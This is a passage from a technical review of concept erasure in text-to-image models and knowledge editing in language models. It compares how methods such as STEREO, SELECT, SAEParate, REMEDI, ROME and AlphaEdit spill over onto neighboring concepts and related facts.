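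κ also comes from the model's own vectors and not from human feature norms. The castle shows why this matters. It has a much lower κ than the cat in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a higher one in Stable Diffusion XL, although people's idea of a castle presumably didn't change between the two releases. No single set of human norms could predict both rankings. Wang and colleagues didn't compare κ with the features that people list or with people's similarity ratings, so whether human overlap predicts the damage is still an open question.

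### A proposed limit on erasure

Wang and colleagues argue that no future method can escape the trade-off, because overlap sets a minimum amount of damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. γ is the average distance that the edit moves the vectors for other concepts' prompts. When a vector moves by a distance d, the probability of drawing a concept can change by at most L × d.

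The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit. Afterwards it may do so with a probability of at most ε, so the probability must fall by at least 1 − ε, which requires the prompt's vector to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse's region, so a fraction κ of their prompts must move at least that far too, which makes their average movement at least κ(1 − ε)/L. The researchers estimate L at about 0.174 by comparing pairs of prompts. With ε = 0.05, horse prompts would have to move by at least 0.95/0.174 ≈ 5.5, and with κ = 0.81, prompts for other concepts would have to move by at least about 4.4 on average.

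The second step doesn't work as stated, because κ is a share of the horse's region, while the proof requires a share of the other concepts' prompts. Suppose a model has learned 100 other concepts with 50 prompts each, and only the horse's seven neighbors overlap with it. Even if all 350 of the neighbors' prompts lay in the shared part, that would be 7% of the 5,000 prompts, not 81%. Wang and colleagues assume that prompts are spread evenly over the regions, which they call mass-volume regularity. But the fraction of prompts in the shared part would then be that part's share of all the other concepts' regions combined, which equals κ only if those regions together are no bigger than the horse's.

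Their own measurements fit this objection. When STEREO erased horses, the vectors for ponies, donkeys and deer moved by about 9.0 on average, and those for castles and cars by 2.1. If seven of 100 other concepts moved by 9.0 and the rest by 2.1, the average would be 2.6. Horses still appeared for 7.5% of the prompts that only hinted at them, and if ε is set to that figure, the bound would require an average of 4.3. The estimate of L could be too low, which would make the required movement too high, but the bound is also supposed to hold for models that know thousands of unrelated things.

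Another gap in the proof is its assumption, "by continuity", that a donkey prompt must move along with a horse prompt. The horse prompt has to move because it produces horses, but a donkey prompt that never produced one already meets the requirement, however close its vector is to a horse's. An edit that treats the two prompts differently would break the assumption. EMBEDIT, the method He and colleagues used to edit single word embeddings, leaves every prompt without the edited word unchanged. It wouldn't meet Wang and colleagues' standard of erasure, because a prompt for a jockey on a racetrack could still produce a horse. But it shows that an edit can move the word "horse" without moving donkey prompts.

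So the formula is better read as describing methods that push everything near the target in much the same way. It describes STEREO quite well. In a separate measurement, the movement of neighbors' vectors, divided by κ, was nearly constant across the original five targets, ranging from 281 to 304. But most of that agreement comes from the contrast between the castle and four animals with similar values of κ. For SalUn, the relation between κ and movement almost disappeared.

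### Methods designed to spare neighbors

To protect similar concepts such as tigers and panthers when erasing cats, Amara and colleagues added them to the list of concepts to preserve. Images of these concepts improved, though not to their original quality, and as the list grew, cats started to reappear. Protecting unrelated concepts such as houses and boats didn't help.

Two of the 13 methods already include protection of this kind. CPE's training has an "anchoring" term that penalizes changes to other concepts. It kept nearly all unrelated concepts but only 72% of neighbors. TRUST, which trains only the neurons most closely associated with the target, kept 76% of neighbors but erased the target slightly less than CPE did.

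A stricter approach is to forbid any change that would affect the protected concepts. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by allowing only weight changes that are perpendicular to the vectors of those concepts. In the earlier example of blue roses, where roses and poppies have a cosine of 0.8, protecting poppies would keep them from moving at all, and roses could still move the whole way. But tulips, which aren't among the protected concepts and have a cosine of 0.8 to roses and 0.7 to poppies, would still move (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.8²) = 67% of the way. The paper's main result is an 80% reduction in harmful images, with some loss of quality, which doesn't show what would happen to a horse's neighbors.

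The choice of replacement matters too. Many methods erase cats by making the model treat "cat" like something else, called an anchor, which is often an empty prompt or a general word such as "sky". In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased ten concepts, varying only the anchor. Anchors very close to the target left too much of it behind, while unrelated anchors erased it well but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was a sibling, meaning something from the same category whose defining features conflict with the target's. SELECT uses a language model to suggest siblings, discards those with the same associations as the target, and picks the one that fits most naturally into the target's prompts. It adds the next-best siblings to the protected list.

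Combined with an editing method called SPEED, which also restricts changes for the sake of other concepts, this gave the following averages for nine targets, including cats, dogs and bananas:

| Anchor | Target still recognized | Synonyms and variants still recognized | Neighbors recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| General word | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% |
| Sibling (SELECT) | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% |

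This is well beyond the 90% and 80% that none of Wang and colleagues' methods reached on average. For dogs, the target with the highest κ, SELECT left 3% of dogs and 4% of their synonyms and variants, while CLIP recognized 99.6% of the neighbors. It seems that a model can forget dogs and still produce neighboring concepts, as long as those neighbors aren't dogs themselves.

The comparison isn't exact. Zhang and colleagues tested only three to five neighbors per target, and if some of these were also on the protected list, the score would be weaker evidence about concepts that nobody thought to protect. The prompts in these tests also named the target or a variant of it, whereas some of Wang and colleagues' prompts only referred to it indirectly. The neighbors did about equally well with all three anchors, so SELECT mainly improved erasure here, and the low damage is probably due more to SPEED.

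Two methods from 2026 try to remove less of the target. In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) train a small network to split the difference that a concept makes to the model's output into four components. They remove only the component that changes with the text but not with the random noise from which the picture starts, which they assume carries most of the concept's identity. A standard image classifier then recognized the erased class in 9.4% of images, down from 90.5%, and the remaining classes in 87.8%. For the next-best method in their comparison, the figures were 30% for the erased class and 84.5% for the remaining classes. The classes come from Imagenette, a set of ten very different things such as churches, golf balls and parachutes, so the result is good evidence that the method does little general damage, but it doesn't test the effect on closely related concepts.

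The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as much longer lists of features, only a few of which are active at a time. To erase a concept, researchers find the features that respond most to it and suppress them while the model generates an image, leaving its weights unchanged. SAeUron works this way. But Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, found that related concepts often share features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so suppressing one concept's features harms the others. Their version, SAEParate, adds a training goal that makes feature lists more similar for images of the same concept and less similar for images of different concepts. In their test with 20 kinds of objects, no feature was selected for more than one kind.

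SAEParate's hardest test comes closer than anything else in the erasure literature to changing one feature of one concept. The model had to stop drawing dogs in a cartoon style but still draw dogs in other styles and other things as cartoons. When SAeUron was used to remove cartoon dogs, it also damaged cartoon flowers. SAEParate removed the unwanted combination 94% of the time and scored between 92% and 99% on the three measures of what should stay. Its average over all four measures was 94.5%, compared with 65.7% for the best earlier method. This suggests that concepts that overlap in one description of a model's activity can be separated in another description of the same activity. On the simpler task of erasing one kind of object, SAEParate removed 95% of targets, compared with 79% for SAeUron, and kept about as much of everything else. However, it needs labeled examples of the concepts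 it separates.

The cartoon test also gives a first hint that, as predicted, a feature shared by many neighboring concepts is harder to change in one of them than a distinctive feature. All the objects can have a cartoon style, and most methods couldn't remove it from dogs alone. But the test includes no distinctive feature for comparison, and being a cartoon isn't typical of dogs.

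## What happens when a language model is edited to change a property of a concept?

A picture of an olive shows its color and shape, but not whether it is edible or grows on trees. Researchers can ask a language model about all of these features, so after changing one, they can check much more of the concept than a picture would show. Most of the models they have edited are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The edited facts are usually about famous people and places, and only a few studies change what a model associates with concepts like olives or pit bulls.

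### Olives made of metal

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, gave everyday concepts new features and measured what happened to their other features. Their method, REMEDI, takes a model's vector h for "olive" and its vector a for "is made of metal", and replaces h with

h + Ma + b

The matrix M and the vector b are learned in training and are the same for every edit. The model, here GPT-J with 6 billion weights, continues its computation from the new vector. Its weights don't change, so it represents the olive as metal only while REMEDI is replacing the vector. In this experiment, REMEDI only added features and wasn't trained to remove any of an olive's original ones.

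The concepts and features came from the McRae norms. For each edit, the researchers looked at three groups of features: those that often occur with the newly added feature, those that people had listed for the concept, and random ones. They compared REMEDI with stating the new feature in the prompt, as in "An olive is made of metal."

| | No edit | Statement in the prompt | REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
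| Average change in probability: correlated features | – | +0.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Average change in probability: original features | – | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Average change in probability: random features | – | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Match with human data: correlated features | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Match with human data: original features | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The last two rows are correlations between GPT-J's probabilities and numbers from the norms, which are how often a feature occurs with the new one (for correlated features) and how many people listed the feature for the concept (for original features). The original features changed by 0.5 points on average, but individual features moved a lot in both directions, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

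The 7.1-point increase doesn't show that correlated features would move together without training, because the researchers trained M and b to produce this result. They took 5,000 pairs of features that often occur together, gave one feature from each pair to a concept that had neither, and adjusted M and b until GPT-J assigned the other a high probability. They tested REMEDI on 5,000 different pairs, so it must have learned something general about how GPT-J represents correlated features. The statement in the prompt involved no such training and raised correlated features by only 0.4 points.

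Edits to facts about famous people are more revealing, because for those edits Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI only to produce the new fact and suppress the old one, with a penalty for disturbing the words in between. When they changed Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. Opera and Venice often occur together in text, but Euler was Swiss, and working in opera wouldn't have changed his birthplace. This is only one example, but it is the kind of side effect we would expect if edits also change properties that are correlated with the new one but don't depend on it.

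### A pit bull that is a cat

Many of an animal's features depend on what kind of animal it is. If someone learns that a pit bull is a cat, they should conclude that it meows, but they have no reason to doubt that it has four legs. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests whether changing the category a language model assigns to something also changes the properties the model assigns to it. The paper reports 976 edits to Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights. Each edit mentioned only the new category, which was in the same broad group as the old one. Multiple-choice questions then covered properties that should change, because the two categories differ in them, and properties that should stay the same, because the categories share them. Nineteen people answered the same kind of question after being asked to imagine, for example, that a pit bull was a kind of cat.

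| | New category given | Right on properties that should change | Right on properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| New category stated in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | – | 86% | 91% |

Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to call the pit bull a cat, but the model still treated it as a dog in almost every other way. ROME did better and hardly damaged the shared properties, but it changed fewer than half of the properties that should have changed. Editing is probably not responsible for some of the shortfall, because Llama 2 did only slightly better when the new category was in the prompt.

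Powell and colleagues also report that edits to "typical" members carried over slightly less well than edits to "atypical" ones (40% against 45% for ROME). By "typical" they mean common in text. They count the Labrador as typical and the Pekingese as atypical, so the result doesn't show whether edits carry over differently for dogs that share more features with other dogs.

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the definitions of 452 concepts with those of other concepts. For example, a publisher might be redefined as a very tall building. The study then tested whether the models still placed known members, such as Victoria University Press, in their original categories. After editing with ROME, Llama 2 reproduced the new definitions with about 92% accuracy but removed only about a third of the members from their categories. Mistral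 7B, edited the same way, removed about a tenth. After fine-tuning, both models reproduced the definitions with 100% accuracy but removed fewer than 1% of the members.

A person who accepted the new definition would presumably agree that Victoria University Press is no longer a publisher. The models seem to store a category's definition and its membership separately enough for an edit to change one without the other. Editing a sentence about a category therefore may not change the whole category. For example, a model that writes "roses are blue" might still describe a particular variety of rose as red.

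### Does a property follow the category or the resemblance?

One possible reason for the patchy inheritance is that models don't pass on properties by category alone. In experiments with the made-up word "daxable", models usually extended a property from birds to other birds, but they were also more likely to extend it to things that resemble birds. Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the internal activity that produces these answers. For example, they copied part of a model's activity from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids. If that part carries the information that one thing is a kind of the other, copying it should change the model's answer from "no" to "yes".

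At the best location in each of four models, the copying had the expected effect 80% to 85% of the time for an ordinary mix of pairs, but only 63% to 67% of the time when category and resemblance conflicted. They conflict for a bee, for example, which the similarity measure rates as more bird-like than a penguin. With a different measure, based on word senses, the drop was only about 3 to 5 points. The researchers conclude that the models combine the two kinds of information. They didn't edit any weights, but if they are right, an edit to what a model knows about birds would probably affect robins more than penguins, and would also affect bees slightly.

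*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for places in newer models. Sakata, Ito and colleagues changed a model's activity so that a city would seem to belong to another country, then asked separately about the city's country, region and continent. If Tokyo moves from Japan to China, it should still be in Eastern Asia. If it moves to France, its region should become Western Europe and its continent Europe. In Llama 3.1 8B, the region and continent stayed correct in 85% of the cases where they should not have changed. When all three should have changed, the new country became more likely than the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%.

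The model got the continent right twice as often as the country, which wouldn't happen if it inferred the continent from the country. The change seems instead to have pushed Tokyo in a broadly European direction, far enough to change its continent but often not far enough to make it French. If so, the continent changed through resemblance, and the result happens to agree with the hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues likewise don't claim that the change travels up the hierarchy step by step.

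### Other facts about the same subject

A correct edit can require many further changes. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these ripple effects. For each of 54 relations, they listed the other relations that depend on it. Changing a person's mother, for instance, also affects that person's siblings, aunts and uncles. These lists are much like the arrows that Sloman's students drew between the features of a robin, except that they cover facts about people, places and organizations.

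Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses these lists to determine which facts an edit should change. It excludes failed edits and questions the model couldn't answer before the edit, so a wrong answer about a fact that should have stayed the same means the model lost something it had known. One of its tests, relation specificity, covers other facts about the edited subject. For example, an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling shouldn't change who his mother is.

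In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) made 100 edits to popular subjects in two standard language models. They used MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads each change over several layers.

| Test | Example | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit worked | Prince has the new sibling | 44% | 99% |
| Other names for the subject | So does Prince Roger Nelson | 100% | 100% |
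| Directly implied facts | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 19% | 6% |
| Facts reached through the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 45% | 39% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | 65% | 41% |

The two models can't be compared because every row below the first counts only successful edits, which differed between the models. Within each model, though, the results are the opposite of what an editor wants. In Qwen2.5, only 6% of the directly implied facts changed as they should have, while 59% of the facts that should have stayed the same were wrong afterward. The older models in the original study did about as badly. GPT-2 scored 38% on relation specificity with ROME and 39% with MEMIT.

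Cohen and colleagues examined ROME's failures across all of their tests. Depending on the model, 73% to 80% were new wrong answers, unrelated text or replies such as "unknown", rather than old answers that the edit had left in place. The model may still contain the knowledge it fails to report after an edit. When the researchers gave an early Llama model the new fact in its prompt instead of editing its weights, relation specificity for one set of edits was 70%, compared with 39% for ROME.

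This fits how ROME works, since it replaces a subject's whole value at once. An edit that gives ducks fur might therefore also disturb the model's information about where ducks live or what they eat, even though neither depends on feathers. Information about ducks may be harder to disturb than information about Prince's relatives, because the typical features of ducks appear in so many different training texts, but the RippleEdits results can't show whether this is true.

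### Other subjects

Meng and colleagues collected their tests of neighboring subjects in a benchmark called CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. For example, if an edit makes English the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model should still give French a higher probability than English as the native language of the philosopher Montesquieu.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the test harder by putting the edited fact in front of each question. In their version, CounterFact+, the model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before it has to complete the sentence about Montesquieu. The table shows how often the right answer remained more likely than the new one:

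| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | Restricted fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J | Restricted fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

On the original test, ROME and MEMIT seem to do little harm to facts about related subjects. Hernandez and colleagues write that ROME changes these facts about 21% of the time, but the unedited GPT-J already gets 17% of the questions wrong, so the edit accounts for about 4 points. The score is crude because it only records which of two answers is more likely. In GPT-J, the average gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the new one fell from about 7.5 points to 5.4 after ROME. The edit therefore shifted the model noticeably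 toward the new answer for related subjects, but the right answer usually remained more likely.

CounterFact+ shows far more damage. Part of the drop comes from the extra sentence, which also lowers the unedited models' scores. But GPT-J edited with ROME scores 30 points below the unedited model, compared with 4 on the original test. For GPT-2 XL, the gap grows from 2 points to 38.

This probably happens because ROME writes such a strong value at the edited subject's name that later words pick it up through attention, which spreads the edit to whatever the text mentions next. Similarity between subjects is a less likely explanation. In one of the researchers' examples, an edit moved the Louvre to Rome in a smaller GPT-2 model. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then turned to where Obama was born, the model answered "Rome", even though Obama has little in common with a museum.

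CounterFact gives only a weak test of the prediction that spillover falls with distance. Its neighbors are subjects that share the old answer, but they may share little else, as with a philosopher and a film star. It also doesn't rank them by similarity or include a matching set of distant subjects. The best evidence is still from Meng's tests, where fine-tuning damaged neighboring facts far more than random ones. That is the predicted direction, but the tests for neighboring and random facts used different kinds of questions and scoring. The prediction doesn't hold at all for REMEDI, because the method changes only the vector of the word it is editing. It affected none of the neighbors in CounterFact, much as EMBEDIT doesn't affect prompts that don't contain the edited word.

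### Edits that avoid protected knowledge

Spillover through similar keys isn't inevitable if an editor knows what to protect. *AlphaEdit* (2024) presents a method that restricts changes to the "null space" of the knowledge that should stay. This means that if k is the key of a protected fact, the change Δ to the weight matrix must satisfy Δk = 0, so that

(W + Δ)k = Wk

and the protected fact keeps exactly the same value. HOSE, one of the methods for erasing concepts from image models, relies on the same idea.

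The invented landmarks from the explanation of ROME show what this can achieve. The Space Needle had the key (2, 1, 1, 0), another Seattle landmark had (2, 1, 0, 1), and a landmark elsewhere had (2, 0, 0, 1). Suppose the editor protects only the landmark elsewhere. The edit then has to ignore everything in the Space Needle's key that lies along the protected one, which leaves r = (0.4, 1, 1, −0.8). The smallest change that still moves the Space Needle all the way to Paris shifts any other key q by

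(r · q) / (r · k)

of the full distance, where k is the Space Needle's key. For the protected landmark this is 0. For the other Seattle landmark it is 1.0/2.8, or 36%, compared with 56% for ROME. If the editor protects that landmark too, its shift also drops to 0, and the Space Needle can still move the whole way.

So the method can protect close neighbors completely, provided that they are on the list and the target's key has something distinct from theirs. The restriction covers only one matrix's response to particular keys, so it wouldn't stop an overly strong edited fact from affecting later words, or preserve the other facts stored under the edited subject's own key. It evidently leaves enough room for the edit itself. Park and Jo tested AlphaEdit on two models that fill in missing words in any order, and 93% of edits with one-token answers worked in one model and 100% in the other.

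In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that an edited matrix's largest singular value grows as edits accumulate, while its smallest hardly changes. By their analysis, this allows each new edit to do more harm than the one before. To limit the damage, their method, PRUNE, shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated change. It preserved much of the models' general ability to reason, summarize and answer questions, which is different from preserving facts about neighboring subjects.

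### How far the new answer is from the old one

Some facts are so tightly connected that none can change alone. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) built a small artificial world of such facts, with 2,048 entities that each appear in three different rings. Each fact is an entity's first, second, third or fourth neighbor in one direction around one ring, so every entity has 24 facts. The researchers trained a two-layer model on sequences of these facts and found that its internal vectors also formed rings.

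They then used ROME to change a single fact, such as which entity comes right after entity 1. The target fact changed, but the vectors of many other entities moved too, and in some cases they no longer formed a ring. They call this representation shattering. They saw similar damage when they edited the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models. This makes sense, because if Thursday comes right after Monday, not everything else about the week can stay the same.

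The damage grew with the distance along the ring between the old answer and the new one. The spillover prediction is about a different distance, the one between the edited concept and another concept that the edit damages. But the result suggests a further test for typical features. If colors work like positions on a ring, making roses pink should do less damage than making them blue. Researchers could compare the two edits while keeping the concept, the old color and the neighboring concepts the same.

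A rose's features constrain one another less strictly than the days of the week do. The edits in this small world were also bound to cause contradictions, so some of the movement may come from the model partially adjusting to the new fact, but that can't explain the complete collapse of a ring, because a consistent adjustment would produce another ring.

### When is a change elsewhere a mistake?

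When REMEDI edits a language model so that olives are made of metal, it also makes "shiny" more likely. The edit didn't specify shininess, but this change is probably correct, because a metal olive should be shiny. If the edited olives were still dull, soft and edible, the edit would have changed a sentence about olives rather than the concept.

The drop from 0.26 to 0.19 in the match with people's lists of original features is harder to judge, because those lists describe ordinary olives. Even a perfect edit would lower the match, since metal olives aren't edible and don't belong in salads, but a poor edit that erased the fact that olives are small might lower it just as much. The edited model should be compared with what people think about metal olives, which the norms don't include. TAXI is better in this respect, because Powell's team asked people to imagine the changed animal and scored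 their answers alongside the model's. People's score of 86% also shows that the consequences of a category change are mostly clear.

The experiments on mutability suggest that a change in a single feature is a correct consequence of an edit if that feature depends on the edited one, and an error if the two merely tend to occur together. Being shiny is correlated with being metal, and so, presumably, is having a handle, because many metal things are tools. A metal olive would be shiny because of the metal, but being metal wouldn't give it a handle. REMEDI's average of 7.1 points combines both kinds of feature. If people sorted the correlated features into those that a metal olive should have and those that it needn't, the same experiment could test whether side effects follow correlation or dependency.

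It could also test for the asymmetry that covariances can't capture. Making olives metal should make them shiny, but making them shiny shouldn't make them metal, since a little oil can also make an olive shiny.

The evidence on this prediction is incomplete so far. The RippleEdits results show fairly clearly that side effects in edited models don't follow dependency, since most implied facts fail to change and many independent ones change anyway, but this doesn't mean that side effects track correlation. Euler's new birthplace suggests that some do, but many of the failures Cohen's team examined were unrelated text or "unknown", which looks more like general damage. To tell correlation from general damage, researchers would have to check whether the wrong answers tend to be things that usually go with the new fact.

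Some changes that follow from an edit aren't clearly right or wrong. Nishi and colleagues imagine an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 most valuable player award to Reggie Miller, and ask whether Jordan's team should still have reached the finals that year. Similarly, with olives, it's unclear whether olive oil should become a liquid metal, come from some other plant or stop existing. People would probably disagree about such questions, so a fair test would leave them out or compare the model's answers with the range of people's answers.

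None of these experiments tests the prediction that removing a central feature disrupts a concept more than removing an equally typical but mutable one. RippleEdits comes closest, by comparing edits to popular subjects with edits to a more random selection. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 54% of the directly implied facts right for the random selection but only 5.5% for the popular subjects. Cohen's team suggest that more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject. But this explanation concerns how much a model knows about the subject, not how central the edited fact is, and models have also read about popular subjects far more often.

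Researchers could fairly easily run the test with bananas and boomerangs on an open language model. The predictions about shared features and crowded regions are also untested, because these benchmarks don't include the comparisons needed to test them.

As with the image models, none of these edits simply removes a feature. To remove a duck's feathers with ROME or MEMIT, an editor would have to specify what covers the duck instead.
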